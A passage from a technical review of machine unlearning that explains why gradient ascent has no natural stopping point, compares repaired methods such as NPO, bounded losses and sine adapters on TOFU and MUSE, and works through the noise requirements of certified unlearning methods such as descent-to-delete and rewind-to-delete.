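On a dataset of flower photographs that none of the models had trained on, the original model scored 0.049 and NegGrad+, the descent-ascent baseline, scored 0.144. Lower scores mean closer to the retrained models, so unlearning with NegGrad+ moved the model further from them. Dolgova and colleagues then froze each network and trained a new output layer to identify the flowers. Accuracy was 90.3% for the retrained models, 89.7% for the original and 84.4% for NegGrad+.

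For SalUn, another unlearning method, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, while adding random features did not. This is good evidence that the missing features cause at least part of the loss. But ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, with no ascent, also lost features, with a similar mismatch of 0.139 and an even lower accuracy of 79.6%.

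## Why gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

Overlap between the forget and retain sets explains much of the damage ascent does. But even if the two sets had nothing in common, ascent would still need an external stopping rule. Ordinary training slows down as the model fits its data, because the loss cannot fall below zero. Ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit, and its steps get larger as the model gets worse.

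### A loss without a maximum

Suppose a model has one weight w and gives the correct label of one example a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its cross-entropy loss on that example is log(1 + e^(−w)), and the size of the gradient is one minus that probability.

| Weight | Probability of correct label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
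| −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0.98 |

With a step size of 0.1, ascent takes about 580 steps to lower the weight from 4 to 0, then 50 steps to reach −4 and 40 to reach −8. After that, every step lowers the weight and raises the loss by almost exactly 0.1, forever. Descent from −4 slows down instead, taking 50 steps to reach 0, about 570 more to reach 4, and about 29,000 more to reach 8.

Because ascent accelerates, it is easy to miss the right moment to stop. If retraining would leave the weight at 2, the correct label should end at a probability of 88%. The probability is still 94% after 400 steps of ascent and reaches 88% after about 490. A hundred steps later, it is below 30%.

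*Negative Preference Optimization* makes the same point about linear classifiers with many classes. Once the model gives the correct label almost no probability, the gradient on that example keeps a constant size, so the model can diverge linearly with the number of steps.

### Growth of weights and gradients

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, extend the argument to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks of ordinary fully connected layers. The final layer gives each of C classes a score, or logit. Let m be the largest amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct one's. Then

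m ≤ loss ≤ log(1 + Ce^m)

If the loss goes to infinity, the logits must grow without limit. The logits are the final layer's weights multiplied by its input activations, so if those activations stay bounded, the weights must grow without limit. If the activations are unbounded, the loss gradient with respect to those weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the product of the activations and an error signal that ascent keeps away from zero.

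A further theorem extends this unbounded growth to the gradients in earlier layers. It assumes that the activations entering the final layer stay bounded, that the layers in between never block the error signal completely, and that a fixed share of the signal lies in the direction that the final layer amplifies most. These assumptions are slightly too weak for the proof, because the fraction of the signal that gets through, or the activations entering the earlier layer, could still shrink towards zero and offset the growth of the final weights.

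Both theorems apply to ascent without a retain term and assume that the loss goes to infinity. In a language model, however, the loss is bounded if the owner freezes the output layer and the normalisation step before it, because the logits then cannot exceed a fixed limit. This bound is probably far above any useful value.

Gradients grew very large even with a retain term when Garg and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product ABᵀ is added to W. Under descent-ascent, the gradient norm reached about 100,000 within 1,000 iterations.

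To fix this, they replace ABᵀ with sin(ωABᵀ), applying the sine to each entry and usually setting ω to 100. Every entry of the update then lies between −1 and 1, and the gradient norm stayed between about 10 and 100. They also tried tanh, which has the same bounds. The method limits how far ascent can move the weights, but ascent still maximises the cross-entropy loss on the forget set.

### Collapse in language models

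A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss on an answer is the sum or average of its losses on the answer's tokens. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the probability of every token in an answer to be forgotten, including common words that the model must still predict in other text.

Many of the experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measure two things:

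- Model utility combines scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts. It is a harmonic mean, so a zero on any component makes the whole score zero.
- Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models. The test looks at how probable each model finds wrong answers relative to a correct one. A p-value below 0.05 usually means that the models differ detectably.

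*Negative Preference Optimization* tested plain gradient ascent on 5% of the authors for ten epochs. Utility quickly dropped to zero, and the model began producing gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, as we would expect if ascent passed near the retrained model and kept going.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, got the same result when unlearning 10% of the authors from Llama-3.2-1B. Plain ascent ended with a utility of 0.000. In a run they logged step by step, the loss on the retain set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12 per token. They ran ascent from only one starting model, which another unlearning method had already modified, and left ascent out of their main comparison because it never converges.

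The change can also be abrupt. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) planted artificial facts in Qwen-7B, then used ascent to remove them. At the smallest unlearning budget, 100, the model still revealed the planted facts at a rate of about 0.87. At 400 and above, it scored zero on all 360 test questions, including ordinary ones, so those runs do not show whether ascent had removed the planted facts specifically.

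Ascent does not always end this way. Garg and colleagues report a baseline on GPT-Neo-1.3B in which a measure of how easily an attacker can extract training text fell from 67.6 to 1.9 after ascent. Reasoning accuracy hardly changed, from 49.8 to 49.7, and perplexity, which is lower for better language models, rose only from 11.5 to 15.8.

Stopping a run early enough can avoid collapse, but someone has to choose when to stop. Garg and colleagues say that published ascent results on TOFU depend on early stopping and on picking the best checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint by forget quality requires the retrained model, which an owner would not have.

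### The missing targets

The right final loss on a forgotten example is the loss that a retrained model would have on it. The model's owner does not know this loss, and it differs from one example to the next. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

Suppose two examples each have their own weight, and both weights start at 4. The first is an ordinary photo, and retraining without it would leave its weight at 3, giving its correct label a probability of 95%. The second is mislabelled, and retraining without it would leave its weight at −1, giving its wrong label a probability of 27%. Gradient ascent updates both weights identically because the two examples have the same loss.

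The target probability is 95% for the first example and 27% for the second, but both examples reach 95% after about 360 steps and 27% after about 590, so no single stopping time is right for both. Stopping each example separately based only on its current loss would not help either, because the two losses are equal at every step.

Georgiev and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10 with SCRUB, which pushes predictions away from the original model's. For each randomly selected image, they fitted a normal distribution to the outputs of retrained models, then tracked how likely the unlearned models' average output was under that distribution. The unlearned models' outputs came close to the retrained models' at different times for different forgotten images, and for many images they then moved away again as SCRUB continued.

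Targets also vary between whole forget sets. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a retrained ResNet-50 image classifier misclassified 5.56% of a random forget set, but 0.00% of one chosen to be as hard as possible to unlearn.

In text, the right target can vary from sentence to sentence. In a plain-language account of the same research, Georgiev, Park and colleagues use the example of removing the Harry Potter books from a language model. Some sentences in the books could have come from any novel, so a model that had never seen the books might still predict them well.

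Unlearning should leave a model unchanged if it never learned the data to be forgotten. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested gradient ascent on a forget set that mixed facts the model had memorised with facts it had never seen. The unseen facts caused most of the damage to the model's performance on the retain set, because their gradients overlapped with the retain set's much more than the memorised facts' gradients did.

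Descent on the retain set alone is enough to unlearn the forget set when the loss is strongly convex, but not for deep networks. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a deep network has usually already fitted the forget set, and further descent on the retain set hardly changes its predictions on those examples. Ascent on the forget set changes these predictions but doesn't specify what they should be.

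If the owner knew the targets, ordinary gradient descent would be enough. Datamodel matching minimises the squared error between the model's outputs and their targets. The gradient of this error shrinks as an output approaches its target and reverses if the output goes past it. When Georgiev and colleagues replaced the estimated targets with outputs from retrained models, examples generally stayed unlearned once they reached their targets, and overshooting was rare.

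### Adding a retain term

Descent-ascent keeps gradient ascent on the forgotten examples unchanged and adds gradient descent on the retain set. The model stops changing when the two updates cancel. As the linear-regression formula in the previous section showed, where this happens depends on the weight of the ascent term, and the resulting model generally differs from the retrained one.

The retain gradient may also be too weak to balance the ascent gradient. Yin and colleagues found this when they applied descent-ascent to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts.

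Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, report similar failures in image generators when they alternated ascent and descent steps. An existing alternative, gradient surgery, removes from the forget gradient the part that lies along the retain gradient:

g_F′ = g_F − [(g_R · g_F)/(g_R · g_R)] g_R

An ascent step along g_F′ leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. Ascent in this direction still has no end point, and Mandal and Gottwald found that it could cause collapse unless they tuned the step size carefully.

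They had more success descending the retain loss after removing the part of its gradient along g_F, and adding a penalty that pushes the two gradients closer to orthogonal. These methods did not collapse in their experiments. But when they trained the unlearned face generator on the forgotten images again, it relearned them faster than a model retrained without them. They conclude that the generator still encoded the forgotten data. On handwritten digits, the unlearned model relearned more slowly than the retrained one.

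Limiting the weights also makes ascent stop. In the one-weight model, subtracting (λ/2)w² from the loss that ascent maximises makes the weight stop at about −10 if λ is 0.1 and at −0.66 if λ is 1. The stopping point depends on λ and is unrelated to what retraining would produce.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* shrinks the weights slightly at each step and mixes in fresh random values to make the forgotten data as slow as possible to relearn. The paper's upper bound on this delay rises with the loss on the forget set, so maximizing the delay also favours higher losses but sets no target for how high they should be. The maximum delay may be well beyond that of a retrained model.

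### Bounded losses

Other repairs replace the cross-entropy loss on the forget set with one that has a limit. *BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the vocabulary. With V tokens, the largest possible entropy is log V. Once a prediction's entropy reaches τ log V, where τ is a chosen fraction, its gradient is exactly zero.

The threshold τ provides a stopping point, but the owner chooses it. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and τ = 0.5, the gradient vanishes when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 360 tokens. A retrained model may be nearly certain of a common word and very uncertain about an invented author's birthplace, so the same threshold cannot be right for both.

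UNDIAL, one of the methods that Yin and colleagues tested, trains the model to match the original model's predictions after the logit of the token to be forgotten has been lowered by a fixed amount. If q is the token's probability after this change and p is its probability under the current model, the gradient with respect to the token's logit is p − q, which is zero when p reaches q and changes sign if p falls below q.

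The gradient therefore behaves like that of a method with known targets, but the targets come from a fixed rule. In the two-photo example, a rule that lowers both logits by 3 would stop both weights at 1, but the ordinary photo's weight should stop at 3 and the mislabelled photo's at −1.

### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) shrinks the update from each example as the model forgets it. NPO was introduced in a 2024 paper and is adapted from preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses. NPO treats each answer to be forgotten as the worse response and leaves out the better one.

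Let r be the probability that the current model gives the forgotten answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss to minimise is

(2/b) log(1 + rᵇ)

where b is a positive constant. (The paper calls it β, which here already means the ascent step size.) Differentiating gives the ascent update multiplied by a weight:

2rᵇ/(1 + rᵇ)

At the start r is 1 and the weight is 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. The weight then shrinks as r falls. For an answer of 20 tokens with b = 0.1, it falls to 0.4 once each token is half as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 once each is a tenth as likely. As b approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes ordinary gradient ascent.

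The table compares the number of steps each method needs in the one-weight model, with a step size of 0.1 and b = 1.

| Change in weight | Ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 580 | 600 |
| 0 to −4 | 50 | 330 |
| −4 to −8 | 40 | 14,400 |

*Negative Preference Optimization* proves that, for a simplified model, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO was the first method to get reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting half the authors. But it only slows the divergence, which the paper describes as perhaps unavoidable. In the one-weight model, NPO reaches the two photos' targets of 3 and −1 after about 360 and 630 steps, and continues past both. NPO scales each gradient according to how far the probability has fallen from its value under the original model, whereas the target depends on the retrained model.

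The slower divergence can still greatly reduce a model's utility. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, used NPO to make a model forget 5% of the TOFU authors. Over ten epochs of six steps each, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the words that carried unwanted information, which they identified with ChatGPT, utility still fell by 74%.

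They offer two explanations. Training on the unwanted words also made the model worse at the ordinary words around them, and a token's probability can fall because other tokens' logits rise, which distorts the model's predictions generally. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) links this kind of uncontrolled change, under both ascent and NPO, to models that wrongly answer "I don't know". Shankar and colleagues warn that ascent or NPO may seem to succeed on standard measures when it has moved probability to other outputs without removing the information.

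### How the repaired methods compare

Garg and colleagues compared their bounded adapters with published results for Phi-1.5 on the TOFU task of forgetting 10% of the authors. Overlap is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's answers match the forgotten ones.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | 0.93 |
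| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Ascent | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Descent-ascent | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Inverted hinge loss | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Descent-ascent with sine adapters | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

The inverted hinge loss, another bounded loss, preserved almost all of the model's utility, but its forget quality was hardly better than the original model's. A stable method can therefore leave most of the unlearning undone. NPO's average overlap was almost the same as the retrained model's, but the test still detected a clear difference between the two models.

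The sine adapters did much better on forget quality and utility, but their overlap was only half that of the retrained model, so by this measure they removed too much. A high forget quality does not rule this out, because the test compares the distribution of scores over all the questions. A model could pass by forgetting some answers too much and others too little.

On MUSE, a benchmark of news articles, the overshoot was larger. A retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing forgotten text and 33.1 for knowledge of its content, while the model with sine adapters scored 0.8 and 5.2. The model with sine adapters also scored lower on knowledge of the retained articles, at 42.1 compared with 55.0. Garg and colleagues count lower scores on forgotten text as better, even below the retrained model's. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they report a forget quality of 0.42 to 0.48 in the table but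 0.85 to 0.92 in the text.

Yin and colleagues found errors in the other direction. They tested fourteen repaired methods, including descent-ascent, NPO and many NPO variants, at three model sizes. At the point in each answer where the model was least certain, they measured the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor.

In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin stayed above the retrained model's. For the smallest model, the retrained margin was −4.01, meaning the correct token had 1/55 of the probability of its main competitor. The repaired methods stopped between −2.33 and −0.14, where the correct token had between about a tenth and nine tenths of its competitor's probability. All fourteen failed the forget-quality test at that size, with a best p-value of around 0.001. Fine-tuning on 20 forgotten examples also restored much of what the models had known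 about the other forgotten examples.

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) also finds that no method is clearly best on every measure, and that model owners must choose between removing content aggressively and staying close to a retrained model. The paper's own method stayed close to the retrained model when it could use a checkpoint saved before training on the forget set. Gradient ascent lacks the information such a checkpoint contains about the model without the forgotten data.

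Even a method that is given targets can overshoot them if its loss does not penalise going past them. Yin and colleagues propose an additional round of training that uses the retrained model's margin on each token as a reference. The loss pushes the margin down less strongly once it falls below the reference, but never pushes it back up. On the smallest model, margins ended up an average of 30.8 below the retrained model's.

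This made relearning harder, but average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and only two of the fourteen models passed the forget-quality test. It also left the forgotten examples exposed to membership inference. The average score of a loss-based attack fell from 0.85 to 0.17, where 0.5 is chance. As with SCRUB, an attacker could identify the forgotten examples because their losses were too high.

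## What a certified guarantee requires

Certified unlearning requires the unlearned model to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a model that never used the forget set. Usually, the owner proves before any deletion request arrives that the unlearned and retrained weights will be at most a distance Δ apart, then adds enough random noise to hide a difference of that size. The repaired versions of ascent can stop almost anywhere, and nothing in their design limits their distance from a retrained model, so they lack the bound that a certificate depends on.

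### Hiding a known distance

Suppose the unlearned and retrained weights are exactly Δ apart, and both models receive Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every weight. For noisy results that come from unlearning, the logarithm of the ratio of their density under unlearning to their density under retraining is normally distributed, with mean Δ²/(2s²) and standard deviation Δ/s. If s is 5Δ, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the logarithm exceeds 1 about once in two million times. That easily satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

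The number of weights does not appear in this calculation, because only the noise along the line between the two models affects the ratio. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use the standard formula

s = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

which gives s = 4.84Δ for the same ε and δ. An exact version of the calculation, which appears in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025), brings this down to about 3.7Δ.

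The guarantee does not depend on the number of weights, but the damage from the noise grows with it. The lowest verification error that Thudi and colleagues reached with DistilBERT at full accuracy was 0.57. Even if 0.57 were a proven limit, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.1 to 2.8 on every weight. DistilBERT has about 66 million weights, most of them smaller than 0.1. The noise vector would have a length of at least 17,000 to hide a distance of 0.57, and it would make the model useless. To use noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, the owner would have to prove that the distance is at most 0.0027.

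### Why a measured distance is not enough

A measurement describes one pair of training runs, but a certificate must hold for every forget set and for nearly all the random choices made in training. In the earlier two-valley example, most pairs of runs end in the same valley, almost 0 apart, while a pair that separates at the ridge ends 2 apart. To show with 95% confidence that such a failure happens less than once in 100,000 runs, an owner would need about 300,000 pairs with no failures. Each pair includes a full retraining run, and the result would apply to only one forget set.

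Choosing the noise to fit a measured distance can also leak information. If a mislabelled photo moved the weights a long way, the model's owner would add more noise than for an ordinary photo, and the amount of noise could reveal something about what was deleted. In a model with a million weights, someone who knew the weights before the noise was added could estimate its standard deviation, s, to within about 0.07%, so a 1% difference would be obvious. To prevent this leak, a second paper by Mu and Klabjan, *Descend or Rewind?* (2025), requires that the bound not encode anything about the specific dataset.

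### Descent-to-delete

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) gives a certificate for strongly convex losses, which have positive curvature in every direction and so a single minimum. The model's owner trains with gradient descent on the full dataset. When a deletion request arrives, they take K more steps from the final weights on the retain set, then add noise.

The distance bound comes from two facts about such losses. Removing a few examples moves the minimum only slightly. At the original minimum the gradients of the forget and retain sets cancel, so if no example's gradient is longer than G, the average retain-set gradient there is at most G|F|/|R| long. With curvature of at least μ everywhere, the new minimum is then within G|F|/(μ|R|) of the old one. Gradient descent also brings any starting point closer to the minimum by at least a fixed factor per step. If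 the curvature is never above σ, a suitable learning rate makes this factor

c = (σ − μ)/(σ + μ)

The required noise therefore shrinks exponentially with K. For the removal of one example from N, Mu and Klabjan give it as

s = 4√2 G cᴷ / [μN(1 − cᴷ)(√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ))]

With 10,000 examples, G = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the noise is 0.006 per weight after ten steps and 0.0007 after twenty.

For later requests, the owner continues from the most recent weights. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that the time per request stays constant or grows only logarithmically with the number of requests, depending on the version. It also distinguishes certificates that cover only the published weights from stronger ones that cover everything the owner stores. If the owner publishes noisy weights but keeps the noiseless ones for the next request, the certificate covers only the published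 weights.

Continuing from the old weights does not always save time. In the one-weight model with data points 4, 1 and 1, the minimum is at 2, and deleting the 4 moves it to 1. Retraining from 0 also starts a distance of 1 from the target, so it takes as many steps as continuing from 2. Descent-to-delete is worthwhile when the old minimum is much closer to the new one than the weights retraining starts from, as it usually is for a small forget set.

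Neither fact holds for neural networks, which can have many minima. If a forgotten example pushed the two-valley model over the ridge, that model is in the valley at 1, while the retrained model is at −1. Training the first model longer on the retain set leaves it at 1, no matter how many steps are taken. Fine-tuning on the retain set, the usual baseline in unlearning papers, is descent-to-delete without the noise, and it has no such certificate for deep networks.

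### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Rewind-to-delete returns to an earlier checkpoint, where the weights from training with and without the deleted data are closer together. The owner trains for T steps and saves the weights at step T − K. On a deletion request, the owner loads that checkpoint, trains for K steps on the retain set and adds noise. With K = T this is retraining, and any smaller K takes less computation.

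In the two-valley example, the weight is −0.005 just before the forgotten example's update and 0.005 just after it. Training on the retain set from the earlier checkpoint leads to −1, as it should, but training from the later one leads back to 1. Rewinding therefore helps only if it goes back far enough, and the proof has to account for whatever happened before the checkpoint.

Mu and Klabjan do not assume convexity, but they require that no example's gradient be longer than G and that the curvature stay between −σ and σ. For gradient descent on the full dataset they prove

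distance ≤ (2G|F|/(σN)) · [(1 + ησN/|R|)^(T−K) − 1] · (1 + ησ)^K

The square bracket covers the steps before the checkpoint. Each of these steps adds a small difference between the two runs, because only one run trains on the forget set, and also enlarges the existing difference. After the checkpoint, both runs use the same data, so these steps add no new difference, but the existing one can still grow by a factor of 1 + ησ per step.

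### Pairing two runs of SGD

SGD adds random batches, and two runs with unrelated batches would drift apart even on identical data. The definition of unlearning compares only the two distributions of models, so a proof may pair the runs in whatever way keeps them closest, provided each run on its own still has the right distribution. Mu and Klabjan choose the batches as follows:

1. Draw each example in the original run's batch at random from the full dataset, with replacement.
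2. If it belongs to the retain set, put the same example in the retraining run's batch.
3. If it belongs to the forget set, put a randomly chosen retained example there instead.
4. After the checkpoint, give the unlearning and retraining runs identical batches.

Retraining still draws uniformly from the retain set, as it would on its own. The batches differ only where a forgotten example came up, which happens for a fraction |F|/N of the draws, and each replacement changes that example's gradient by at most 2G. If ρ is the largest factor by which a step can stretch a difference, the average distance satisfies

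average distance ≤ (2ηG|F|/N) · (ρᴷ − ρᵀ)/(1 − ρ)

The value of ρ is 1 + ησ for a nonconvex loss, 1 for a loss that is convex but not strongly convex, and √(1 − ημ) for a strongly convex loss if the learning rate is small enough. When ρ is 1, the fraction becomes T − K. The strongly convex bound in the main text has μ where it should have 1 − ρ, which makes the bound too small by a factor of about 2/η. The appendix has the correct version.

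The table applies these formulas to a run of 1,000 steps in which the owner forgets 1% of the data, with η = 0.01, G = 1 and σ = 1. In the strongly convex case μ is 0.5.

| Steps after the checkpoint, K | Nonconvex | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no unlearning) | 419 | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 416 | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 900 | 264 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 (retraining) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For strongly convex losses, the later steps erase most of the difference, so K doesn't have to grow with the length of the original run. Reaching a bound of 0.01 takes at most about 830 steps after the checkpoint, even if the original run took a million.

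The nonconvex bound is nearly useless here. Each step moves the weights by at most 0.01, so two runs of 1,000 steps from the same starting weights end at most 20 apart. The formula gives a tighter bound only if K is above 995, and unlearning then saves almost nothing over retraining.

These results also bound only the average distance, but a certificate needs a bound that fails with probability at most δ. Mu and Klabjan get one from Markov's inequality, which implies that if the distance averages at most Δ, it exceeds Δ/δ with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.00001, this multiplies the noise by 100,000, although they describe the effect on the dependence on δ as a small drawback. Even the strongly convex bound of 0.002 would require noise of about 900 on each weight.

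Much of the required noise comes from the choice of inequality. For a convex loss, the distance is at most 2ηG/b times the number of forgotten examples drawn before the checkpoint. With batches of 100 and K = 900, that number averages 100 and exceeds 150 less than once in 100,000 runs. The distance is then almost always below 0.03, so noise of about 0.15 would be enough, instead of 9,700.

The argument so far assumes projected SGD, which keeps the gradients bounded by moving the weights back into a bounded region whenever they leave it. For ordinary SGD, Mu and Klabjan instead assume limits on the variability of the gradients and on the loss at the starting weights. Their resulting bound stays above zero even when the forget set is empty, because the proof bounds each run's random variation separately instead of pairing the two runs' batches.

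Descent-to-delete with SGD also has a proven certificate, but only for strongly convex losses and a small enough forget set, less than a seventh of the data at best. All the runs approach the same minimum, so the proof can bound the average squared distance, which makes the extra factor in the noise 1/√δ, or about 316 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The bound falls exponentially with K, but only to a floor proportional to √η, because SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving around the minimum. The floor disappears if the model can fit every example perfectly.

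### Running training backwards

An owner who saved no checkpoint can try to reconstruct one. Rearranging the formula for a step of gradient descent on the full training loss gives

wₜ = wₜ₊₁ + η ∇L(wₜ)

This looks like gradient ascent, but the gradient is at the earlier weights, which are the unknown. Mu and Klabjan find them by minimising

−L(x) + ‖x − wₜ₊₁‖²/(2η)

over x. If the learning rate times the largest curvature is below 1, this problem is strongly convex and its one solution is the previous set of weights.

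In the one-weight model, the result of undoing a training step depends on the weight at which the gradient is evaluated. Gradient descent on 4, 1 and 1 together, starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, reaches 0.2 after one step. Ordinary ascent uses the gradient at 0.2, which is −1.8, and moves back to 0.02. The implicit equation w = 0.2 + 0.1(w − 2) uses the gradient at the earlier weight and gives the correct value, 0. After 50 steps of training and 50 steps back, ordinary ascent ends at 0.79, while the implicit version still returns to 0.

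Besides using different arithmetic from the usual method, implicit ascent raises the loss on all the training data and has a definite stopping point, the checkpoint. It also does not unlearn anything by itself, since the forget set's influence falls only when the owner trains forward again without that set.

Running training backwards amplifies errors because it expands the directions that training had compressed. On a small network trained on hospital records, the reconstructed checkpoint was 0.07 from the true one after reversing 10% of training and 2.9 after reversing 49%. On a ResNet-18 trained on faces, the error was 1.2 after reversing 7%. Mu and Klabjan consider the reconstructions quite faithful for models of this size, but the certificate assumes an exact checkpoint. By the earlier calculation, hiding an error of 1.2 would require noise of more than 4 on every weight. For the ResNet,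 the extra computation took two to five minutes on top of 4.6 hours of training.

### Accuracy and cost of rewinding

In the main experiments, Mu and Klabjan used saved checkpoints. They trained the ResNet-18 to label photos of 100 celebrities as male or female, then deleted all the photos of a few people, about 2% of the data. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

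| Model | Noise per weight | Forget set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0 | 0.998 | 0.985 |
| Rewound by 7% | 0 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| Rewound by 74% | 0 | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Rewound by 74% | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.953 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's performance on the forgotten people, while rewinding brought it close to the retrained model's. This is good evidence that rewinding matters for deep networks. With noise, performance on the forget set fell well below the retrained model's. Mu and Klabjan count a larger drop as better unlearning, but part of the drop is general damage, since the noise also lowered performance on the test set.

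Rewinding by 19% took 0.91 hours, compared with 4.57 hours for the original training, and needed only one extra copy of the weights. The Hessian-free method of Qiao and colleagues unlearned almost instantly but needed more than four days of training and preparation. In a small test on a language model with 7 billion parameters, rewinding also came slightly closer to retraining than fine-tuning did. But rewinding by 67% did no better than by 33%, so the differences may be noise.

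The certificates behind these models are extremely weak. With the constants that Mu and Klabjan publish for the hospital network, the distance bound is about 100 after rewinding by 10% and still about 85 after rewinding by 74%. At ε = 1, a bound of 85 requires noise of more than 300 per weight. With the noise of 0.01 that they used, the same bound gives an ε of about 36 million. They acknowledge that all the certified methods they tested were accurate only at very high ε, where ε is useful only for comparing settings.

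Even those figures depend on estimates, because they use the largest gradient and curvature observed, which may not be the largest possible. The formula for the curvature is also printed upside down, and if the calculation used it that way, the true bound is far larger. Finally, the experiments used large batches, while the theorem assumes gradient descent on all the data.

### Noisy fine-tuning

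Koloskova and colleagues avoid assumptions about the loss by limiting what the unlearning procedure can do. The owner scales the original weights down to length C₀ if they are longer, then trains on the retain set. Each step clips the gradient to a length of at most C₁, shrinks the weights slightly and adds fresh noise. Any two models therefore start at most 2C₀ apart, and each step with learning rate η can add at most 2ηC₁ to that distance, whatever the shape of the loss.

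The fresh noise gradually hides the starting point. Without the shrinking, T steps give a certificate if the noise in each has variance

s² = 9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T)

For C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and η = 0.01, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is 200 steps with noise of 29 at each step. Adding all the noise at once, right after shortening the weights, requires noise of 194. Koloskova and colleagues present the smaller noise per step as the advantage. But the total over 200 steps is about 407, so the benefit depends on training repairing some of the damage between steps.

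A variant reduces the norm of the weights themselves after every update. It needs fewer steps but often more noise in each. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues found no violation of the variant's certificate.

Once the noisy steps have met the target, the owner can fine-tune on the retain set without noise or clipping. This cannot weaken the certificate, because the retain set contains none of the deleted examples. But it changes the reference for comparison to a model trained on the retain set and then put through the same noisy procedure. Mu and Klabjan regard this guarantee as weaker than matching ordinary retraining.

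The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10 after forgetting a random 10% of the data, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The network had only 20,000 weights.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Clipped gradients | Clipped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the noisy phase leaves some of the original training intact, but the settings they give for one run with clipped gradients make this doubtful. Each step halves the weights, so after 30 steps less than a billionth of the original weights is left, under noise of about 0.3 per weight. Accuracy fell to almost zero, then overtook retraining after about one epoch of fine-tuning. A more likely explanation for this recovery is that the noisy weights were a better starting point than the usual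 random ones.

The savings were smaller on a stronger model. Koloskova and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on public images and trained and unlearned only a three-layer network on top of it. This reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine epochs, about 10% faster than retraining, and 60% on CIFAR-100 in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Training with differential privacy from the start, which needs no unlearning step, never passed 20% on CIFAR-100, even at ε = 50. They identify the number of weights as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models, since every weight receives noise.

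### Using curvature

For convex models, the owner can reach the new minimum in far fewer steps by using the Hessian. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) analyses linear models with losses such as logistic loss, plus a penalty on large weights. It assumes that the original model is at the exact minimum for the full dataset.

With a penalty of strength μ, they show that the old and new minima are at most

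(|F|/N) · π/μ

apart, where π is the length of the forget set's average gradient, including the penalty, at the retrained weights. A deletion is therefore easy when the retrained model already predicts the forgotten data well. In the one-weight example, where the curvature of the loss takes the place of the penalty, the gradient of the forgotten 4 at the retrained weight of 1 has length 3. The bound is a third of that, or 1, which is the exact distance from 2 to 1.

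The owner can verify how close the model is to the retrained weights without knowing them. When the curvature is at least μ, any point where the retain-set gradient has norm below μΔ lies within Δ of the minimum. The owner can therefore fix Δ and the noise in advance, then train until the gradient is small enough. This test doesn't work for a deep network, where a small gradient shows only that some stationary point may be near.

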